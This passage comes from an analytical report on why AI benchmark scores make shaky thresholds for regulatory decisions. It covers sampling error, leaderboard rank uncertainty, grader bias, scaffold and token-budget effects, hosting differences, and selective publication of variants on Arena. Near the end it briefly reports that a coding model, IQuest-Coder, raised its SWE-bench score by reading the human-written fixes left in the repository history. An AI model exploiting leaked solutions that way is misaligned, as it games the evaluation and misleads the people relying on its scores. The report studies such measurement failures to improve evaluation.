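The last line applies to an institution worried about both false alarms and misses, which would need a test almost eleven times as long as GPQA Diamond. The first line is easier to satisfy because it does not account for misses. With the threshold at 80%, a model whose true rate is exactly 80% will fail to trigger the rule about half the time, however long the test is.

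Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference between two models. In a worked example that assumes no random variation in the answers, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, with a 5% false-positive rate. On a 198-question test with such variation, the smallest difference that evaluators could reliably detect was 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. Miller assumes that the models average near 50%, where random error is largest, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic for models near 80%. Even so, a three-point lead on a 198-question test is weak evidence that one model is better.

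Comparing two models' answers question by question is much more precise than comparing only their overall scores, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel out. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must exceed 11 points to be significant if the evaluator has only the two overall scores from single runs. If the evaluator matches the questions and averages over many runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

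Random error affects the exemption in the EU's code of practice, which requires a new model to score no higher than a reference model "within a negligible margin of error". A company that has both models can run them many times on the same questions and justify a margin of a few points. Someone with only two published percentages would need a margin several times wider, and the condition would then exclude very few models.

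### One model between 74% and 80%

The formula also explains why Epoch AI found no significant effect of prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, although the model's average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. At 77%, each single-run score has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 4.2 points and must exceed 8.3 points to be significant. That threshold is too strict here because every setting used the same questions. If only the answers vary, the threshold drops to about 6 points, which makes the gap between 74% and 80% borderline. But those were the lowest and highest of several results, which are further apart than a typical pair.

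The prompt could still easily have an effect of two or three points, which a test of 198 questions would probably not detect. For a trigger, it matters little whether the prompt or chance caused the difference. Either way, the rule has to state in advance how many runs count, which settings they use, and that the result is their average.

### Verdicts that flip in manufacturing

Factories routinely make threshold decisions of this kind. Before approving a part, a manufacturer measures a sample and calculates a capability index, which is the distance from the average measurement to the nearest tolerance limit, relative to the spread of the measurements. Manufacturers commonly approve the part if the index is at least 1.33. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) analyzes how reliable these decisions are.

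If the true index is exactly at the limit, the chance of approval provably approaches 50% as the sample grows. A larger sample narrows the range around the limit where the verdict is uncertain, in proportion to 1/√*n*, but doesn't eliminate it. With 32 measurements, a typical number, the verdict was wrong more than 30% of the time when the true index was within 0.05 of the limit.

Jiang and Yang then used real data on 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, resampling each set of 32 measurements 5,000 times. Most verdicts never changed, so the median reversal rate was zero. But for 7.84% of the dimensions, the verdict flipped in more than a fifth of the new samples. Nearly all of the instability occurred close to the limit.

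With AI models, more cases are likely to fall near the threshold, because someone who wants early warning of a new ability will probably set it a little above the best current score, and the leading models then approach it together. A part with a true index of 1.33 may stay there for years, but new models keep improving, so random error mostly affects *when* the trigger fires. If true scores rise by three points a month, a three-point error makes the trigger fire about a month early or late. When many models are tested, it is more likely to fire early, because one model with a large enough upward error can set it off.

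The usual remedy in manufacturing is a safety margin. Jiang and Yang calculate that a manufacturer with 32 measurements would have to demand 1.62 instead of 1.33 to reduce the chance of approving a part that is exactly at the limit from 50% to 5%. They offer this as a measure of the hidden risk and do not recommend that everyone adopt the higher limit.

For a single run of GPQA Diamond and a threshold of 80%, the corresponding margin is 4.7 points. An institution that mainly wants to avoid false alarms would act at a score of 84.7%. If its main concern is misses, it should act at 75.3%, so that a model whose true rate is 80% scores below that level only 5% of the time. But a model whose true rate is 77% would then trigger action in about 70% of single runs.

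### Why ranks are noisier than ratings

Ratings based on votes have a standard error too. Suppose a model wins about half of its *N* votes. The standard error of that share is 50/√*N* percentage points, and on the chess scale each point is worth about 7 rating points when two models are evenly matched. The 95% interval is therefore roughly

± 680 / √*N*.

For a model with 2,974 votes, this formula gives ±12.5 points. Arena showed ±13 for a model with that many votes in November 2026, in a version of its text leaderboard that leaves out ties. The formula understates the error for the most heavily tested models, probably because it treats the opponents' ratings as exactly known. For a model with 99,520 votes, it gives ±2, while Arena showed ±4.

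An error of four points on a rating of about 1,500 can leave a model's rank uncertain by many places. The model with 99,520 votes was in 20th place, but its rank could have been anything from 12th to 30th. The model in 24th place, rated two points lower but with only 2,974 votes, could have been anywhere from 9th to 48th.

Ranks are this uncertain because the models are close together. The 17 models from 13th to 29th place were within 16 points of one another, and a 16-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. A small change in one model's rating can move it past a dozen others. Its rank also depends on the errors in all the other ratings, so it can drop several places because of votes between other models.

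Arena calculates each model's range of possible ranks from the models' confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Eleven models had intervals entirely above 1505, the upper end of the 20th-placed model's interval, so that model's best possible rank was 12th. Ranks are more reliable where the gaps between scores are wider. On the default version of the leaderboard, the leader had an interval of ±10 but a possible range of only 1st to 3rd, while the model in ninth place had an interval of ±4 and a possible range of 4th to 20th.

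Some methods of estimating the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold are unreliable. The common method is to resample the data many times and record how the ranking changes. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) instead test every pair of models, correct for the number of tests, and count how many rivals are significantly better or worse than each model. In their simulations where some models were truly equal, the ranges from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their method.

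Rankings from smaller contests are even less certain. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between coding agents, ranked eleven combinations of model and scaffold, but no two neighbours in the ranking could be told apart with 95% confidence. The winner's true rank could have been anywhere from first to fifth.

First place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, from an older set of Arena data changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. A rule that applied to "the top-ranked model" would have applied to a different model without those two votes.

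A rule that must use rankings could at least require a clear difference between models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as unresolved whenever the confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero. On Arena's leaderboard, that would leave the order of many neighbouring models unresolved.

### What error bars cannot repair

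An error bar describes how much a score would change if somebody repeated the same procedure with new questions, new answers or new votes. If the procedure is biased, the error bar is centered on the wrong value, and more data narrows it without correcting the bias.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied tests in which one AI model grades another's answers. On 141 responses from a safety test, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and disagreements between graders about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Conventional standard errors omit both sources of variance. In two applications they were 53% to 70% too small, so the true error was two to three times the stated one.

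Adding questions makes the problem worse, because it narrows the confidence interval without reducing the grader's error. Suppose a grader inflates scores by two points. On a test of 200 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 80% extends 5.5 points either way and will usually still include the true value. On 10,000 questions, it extends only 0.8 points either way and will almost always miss the true value.

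Rankings have the same weakness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 pairs of models in which the better model was known in advance. The main AI grader put 12 pairs in the expected order every time it was run, but the count fell to 8 when other graders also had to agree. An institution that checked the ranking by rerunning the same grader would have overestimated its reliability.

Human votes can be biased too. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the extra votes narrowed the confidence intervals, but they also favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias to its statistical model, but the confidence intervals would have looked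 just as narrow if it hadn't noticed the biases.

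## How the test setup changes the score

The same model's score can change by ten points or more depending on the test setup. The tester chooses the scaffold, the number of attempts, the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), the computer the model works on and the company that hosts the model. A poor choice can lower the score on every run. The effects are largest on agentic tests, where a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps.

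### Scaffolds and tools

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from real open-source programs. The model gets the code and the report, and automated tests check its repair. When Epoch AI changed only the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The scores in its chart range from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Whether a model reached a 65% trigger could therefore have depended on which scaffold the tester used.

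The scaffold matters this much because it controls what the model sees and what it can do. The SWE-agent scaffold, for example, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. Models differ in how well they use such tools. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that some models often failed to call the tools at all, which ended the attempt. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. More tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

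Some recently measured effects are far larger than Epoch AI's. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the same four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long planning tasks, MiniMax M3 averaged 12.7% with a scaffold called Pi CLI and 87.0% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek V4 Flash leading MiniMax M3 by 16 points with Pi CLI but trailing it by 36 with Codex CLI. On VitaBench, a test of multi-step service requests, however, MiniMax M3's score stayed between 45% and 51% across the same four scaffolds.

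A bad match between model and scaffold can be hard to notice. On a test of office work over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 with Codex CLI and 70 with another scaffold, OpenCode. All the Codex CLI runs ended normally, so an evaluator who checked only for crashes would have had no reason to doubt the low score.

Other studies found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. With such a small sample, the 95% interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev also used nearly the same instructions in all three scaffolds, which removed one of the usual differences. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test built from investment-banking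 work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their models. Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled results for Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5.

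Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold, but an institution writing a rule can't safely assume that scores no longer depend on the test setup. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, scores have less room to differ near the top of a test, and MiniMax M3, which had the 74-point swing on LOCA-Bench, is a 2026 model.

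### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

Evaluators have three common ways of turning repeated attempts into a score. The single-attempt score is the average success rate of one try. Best of *k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds. Majority voting takes the answer that the model gives most often. If the model succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

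1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Take a model that faces 100 questions. It answers 70 of them correctly 80% of the time, and the other 30 correctly 20% of the time. With five attempts, and a vote that counts as right when at least three answers are right, the expected scores are:

| Scoring rule | From the 70 easier questions | From the 30 harder questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56 | 6 | 62% |
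| Majority of five | 66 | 2 | 68% |
| Best of five | 70 | 20 | 90% |

A trigger set at 65% would fire on the voting and best-of-five scores but not on the single-attempt score. At 80%, it would fire only on the best-of-five score. Voting raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. It also requires answers that a program can compare, such as letters or numbers, so it suits exam questions better than software repairs.

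Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI on 45 tasks from SWE-bench. It scored 65.6% on average, and 86.7% when they counted the best of four attempts.

A model can also get several chances within one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 999 submissions per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. The gain over the first submission ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they weren't.

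The right score for a trigger depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer network knows when an attempt has worked and can discard the failures, so best of *k* is a fair measure of that risk. A patient who receives five different medical answers can't tell which is right, so the single-attempt score is closer to what the patient gets. McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running the code.

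### Thinking and token budgets

Developers let testers set how much a model reasons before it answers, and this setting can matter as much as the choice of model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 at high and minimal effort as two different models. More reasoning isn't always better. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per step because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there.

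The total token budget limits how long the model can keep working. McFadyen and colleagues raised it from the level typical of published results to between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the test. Here are the average gains across the six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
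| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software tests don't mean that token budget is unimportant there, since testers already allow millions of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and several colleagues work, started from a lower budget in *More compute, more capability*. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models had almost nothing left to gain from working longer, even at 16,000 tokens.

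For cyberattack tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens).

Each additional point on the score takes more tokens than the one before. In AISI's tests of longer attacks on simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special technical skill to get these gains.

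A small token budget mostly cuts off attempts at long tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a person would need. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

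Suppose a rule fires at a horizon of 14 hours, but the tester uses the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens. The measured horizon then has to rise from 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months at this budget, the rule would fire roughly 13 months late. The gap between the two budgets is also growing, since among models from the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger one.

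A larger token budget stops raising a model's score once the model has as many tokens as it needs. When METR quadrupled Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, its time horizon barely changed. Testers can tell whether a budget is large enough only by increasing it and checking whether the score still rises.

### Time limits and computing power

Some tests limit time instead of tokens. Vats and Golev stopped each attempt after 15 minutes, and 36 of their 300 attempts failed because time ran out. A time limit also includes time spent waiting for the model host's servers, so a slow connection can look like a lack of ability.

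The computer the model works on can also affect the score, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated that amount as a hard limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even for an instant. Anthropic then ran the whole test under six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

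Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strict limit, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit. The score hardly changed up to the threefold limit, since most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that it rose almost 4 points, more than the remaining errors could explain, because the model could use approaches that need a lot of memory. The total spread was 6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

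A tight memory limit also favours some models over others. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. Both approaches are valid, but the limit determines which one succeeds. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on such tests unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure the effect.

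### Access routes and hosts

In November 2025 the Chinese developer MiniMax reported one of the largest score differences caused by the interface used to access a model. Its M2 model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and works best when each new step includes its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface doesn't pass that reasoning back, so the model loses track of its plan. On a version of tau-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, MiniMax (2025) reported a score of 87 with the earlier reasoning and 64 without it, a difference of 23 points. The difference was 12.6 points on a web-research test but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax recommended its own interface in the same post, so it had a commercial reason to stress the gap. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

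Many companies host models that anyone can download, and some do it better than others. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it scored around 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst. Random error on this test is a few points, so chance can't explain a gap of 40 points.

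Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. For its public results, it normally clears up such errors first, so a careful tester's published scores should differ much less between hosts. Less careful testers may miss these problems, especially cut-off answers, which are easier to overlook than error messages.

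Hosting providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. Providers tend to fix serving bugs in the weeks after a release, but independent testers want to publish as soon as a model comes out, so a new model's first public score is the one most likely to be too low.

### Which number should a trigger use?

Epoch AI says that for agentic tests, a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the frontier requires leading products such as Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, chose a standard scaffold for its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that every model runs in the same plain command-line scaffold to keep the comparison fair.

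Testing every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it can understate what a model can do. On SWE-Bench Pro, the six leading models in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' comparison scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it reached 55.4% with Claude Code. An institution that set its trigger at 50% and relied on the standard scaffold would have missed an ability that any Claude Code customer could already use.

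Zhang, Xu and colleagues also doubt that a standard scaffold is neutral, because its design suits some models better than others. In *AgencyBench* (2026), two Chinese models scored 10.6% and 8.6% higher with Anthropic's development kit than with the benchmark's own scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a standard scaffold if testers disclose it. Alternatively, they suggest testing every model with several scaffolds and reporting how much of the variation comes from each.

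The best available scaffold can cost far more to run, as the fortyfold difference in tokens suggests. Companies also update their products, so another tester may be unable to repeat the result a few months later. Picking the highest of several scores also tends to overstate performance. If four scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest will on average be about 3 points too high. The problem is worse on small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one scaffold setting changed a model's result by 4 tasks out of 15, a difference similar in size to the random error.

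Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agentic benchmarks and estimated the reliability of their rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the model scores by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from testing too few scaffolds. An insurer that covers one bank's chatbot needs a result for the exact system the bank uses. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do with any scaffold needs something closer to a ranking of models, which a leaderboard with one scaffold per model can't provide.

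For a trigger meant to catch danger, the score from the best available scaffold is a better guide than the standard score, because a determined user won't stick to the standard scaffold. Using the standard score as a first filter keeps the expense manageable. With a threshold of 50% and a known gap of about 9.5 points, a tester would run the stronger scaffolds on any model that scores above 40.5% in the standard setup. All six leading models on SWE-Bench Pro would have qualified for this further testing. Testers would need to remeasure the gap regularly, since METR found almost none for one model and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found more than 70 points for another.

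Comparisons between two models need equal conditions and a large enough token budget. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget can hide their lead. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets, especially for safety thresholds. This matters for the exemption in the EU's code of practice, because a developer benefits if its new model scores no higher than an older one.

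### Late triggers and early ones

Most setup errors delay a trigger, because they are much more likely to hide an ability the model has than to make it show one it lacks. An unsuitable scaffold, a small budget, a strict memory limit, an interface that drops the model's reasoning and a faulty host all lower the score. If scores rise by three points a month, the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 lost with the standard scaffold would delay a trigger by about three months.

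A trigger fires early when the test gives the model help that its users won't have. If users get one attempt and can't check the answer, this help includes best-of-*k* scoring and telling the model whether it was right. It also includes unlimited memory if customers will run the model on small machines. The clearest case is a test environment that contains the solutions. The Decoder reports that a small model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by reading the human-written fixes in the program's stored history, which the testers had failed to remove.

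Correcting a test setup can also trigger a decision even when the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that performance improved significantly. A rule tied to that score could have triggered a decision about a model that had already been on sale for months.

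## Developers' own scores and selective publication

The first scores for a new model usually come from the company that built it. Epoch AI has checked eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond and found them largely accurate. Selective publication is a bigger problem. A company can test many versions of a model on many benchmarks and publish only the favorable results, which overstates the model's performance even if every published score is accurate.

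### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers and compared the announced GPQA Diamond score with its own measurement.

| Model | Announced (%) | Epoch AI's result, ± one standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 ± 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 ± 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 ± 2.8 | +2.8 |
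| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 ± 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 ± 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 ± 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own result. The largest ratio was 1.0, below the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

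This check could easily have missed small amounts of inflation. GPT-5's announced score would have had to be 4.3 points too high for the difference to be significant, and Claude Opus 4.1's more than 6 points. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI used an outside figure that Mistral endorsed. Six of the seven developers that published their own scores announced a higher score than Epoch AI measured. The average excess is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. That is compatible with no inflation or with two or three points of it, but hardly with five.

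The sample was also small and favourable. It included only the best model that Epoch AI had tested from each developer, all released between 2023 and 2025. It did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose announced and measured scores differed by ten points. A short multiple-choice test also gives a developer few settings to adjust.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had scored the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

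The method behind that figure is rougher than Epoch AI's. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that the project used an AI model to match the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and to judge whether test methods were comparable when the databases lacked that information. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlapping data, and the project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method. The page's worked example compares a developer's GPQA Diamond score of 83.7% with an outside tester's 83.5%. It describes this 0.2-point gap as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 5.0 points.

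Both results could still be right, because setups differ much more on agentic tests than on GPQA Diamond. The five-point gap probably reflects more generous setups rather than dishonesty. Whatever the cause, if scores rise by three points a month, a rule based on developers' announcements will fire about seven weeks earlier than the same rule based on outside scores.

### Twenty-seven private variants

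The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that developers were testing in secret, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their own identity.

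*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

To measure the benefit of such testing, Singh and colleagues submitted private variants of their own. They first entered the same model twice under different names, and the two copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each rating had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so chance can easily explain the 17-point gap. A developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from that variation. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored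 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That 38-point gap is just about too large to be explained by chance alone.

The paper also simulates the effect of testing more variants. It reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another, so neither figure deserves much weight.

Frequent testing also gives developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Since 7.3% of users' requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, a developer with one month's requests already has some of the requests its models will be tested on the next month.

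To see how much training on the site's data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that requests and answers from the site made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site, using an AI model to pick the better answers. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 rating points on the chess scale. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no site data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. Training on the site's data therefore made the model better at producing answers this judge preferred for this kind of request, with no sign that it improved the model's general knowledge.

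Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its operators before the study began. The researchers disclose this in the paper.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It notes that the simulated gains depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose, and that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals. It also objects that the training experiment used a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard. These objections are fair. LMArena puts the gain from private testing at about 11 rating points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

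Both sides have a reasonable argument about whether the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, had published rules that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model early. LMArena says every developer had this right, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules did not make this clear.

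LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, replied in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that this misses the point, because the developer picks which model to release after seeing all the scores. He asked for a note beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the others.

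### How far the best of 27 rises above its true level

A short calculation shows who is right about the size of the effect. Suppose a company tests *N* variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of *μ*, and that each measured rating has an independent random error with standard error *σ*. The chance that one variant scores below *μ* + *zσ* is Φ(*z*), the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. The chance that all of them do is

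Φ(*z*)^*N*.

The highest score is equally likely to fall above or below the point where this equals one half. For 27 variants, that requires Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/27) = 0.975, so *z* is about 1.95. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the best score is occasionally very lucky:

average highest score of 27 ≈ *μ* + 2.0*σ*.

With 3,000 votes on a rating, the standard error is about 6.3 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires before it lists a model, it is about 11. The gains from luck alone are then:

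| Equally good variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Rating points, 3,000 votes each | Rating points, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests is close to the 14 in the table. Thirteen points is enough to pass many rivals on a leaderboard where 17 models were within 16 points of one another, and it matters even more for a fixed threshold. If the threshold is two standard errors above the true rating, one test crosses it by luck about 2% of the time, while the best of 27 crosses it 46% of the time.

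The much larger gains in the simulation by Singh and colleagues require variants that really do differ. Call the spread of their true ratings *τ*. The highest of 27 measured ratings then lies about 2.0 × √(*τ*² + *σ*²) above the average variant, and the share of this gain that is real is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

With *σ* at 6.3 points and *τ* at 20, the winner scores about 42 points above the average variant, and about 38 of those points reflect a real difference, though only in what LMArena's voters prefer. LMArena would call this a success, since the leaderboard has helped the company find its best model. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well on the site, and a company with 27 variants can find the one that suits those preferences.

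Retesting removes the part of a score due to luck if the new votes are for the exact version on sale and the old votes no longer count. If the old votes stay in the average, the new ones only dilute the error. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, a 13-point gain from luck would shrink to about 8 points. Reducing it to about one point would take 27,000 new votes.

A rerun corrects less of the inflation from selective publication when a benchmark's questions are fixed, because a variant that won on questions that happened to suit it will do well on them again.

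### What Arena has changed

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and the mark stays until enough new votes have come in. LMArena's first promise covered only developers with more than ten variants in testing at once, but it specified 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, requires only "enough".

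The policy also requires a developer that wants a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the version voters see is identical to the one customers will get. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score.

Developers may still test several variants privately and see the results, and the policy does not require them to disclose how many they tested. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with about 400 public models. An institution that uses Arena ratings should ignore all preliminary scores and ideally calculate the rating from votes cast after release. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only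 votes from that month onwards.

### Error, setup or selection?

When an announced score and an outside score disagree, the reason matters, because each cause has a different remedy.

Plain errors in developers' scores are the easiest problem to fix. IQuest-Coder's developer first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, it corrected the figure to 76.2% after rerunning the test in an environment where the model could no longer look up the solutions. The first figure would have triggered any decision set for a score of 80%.

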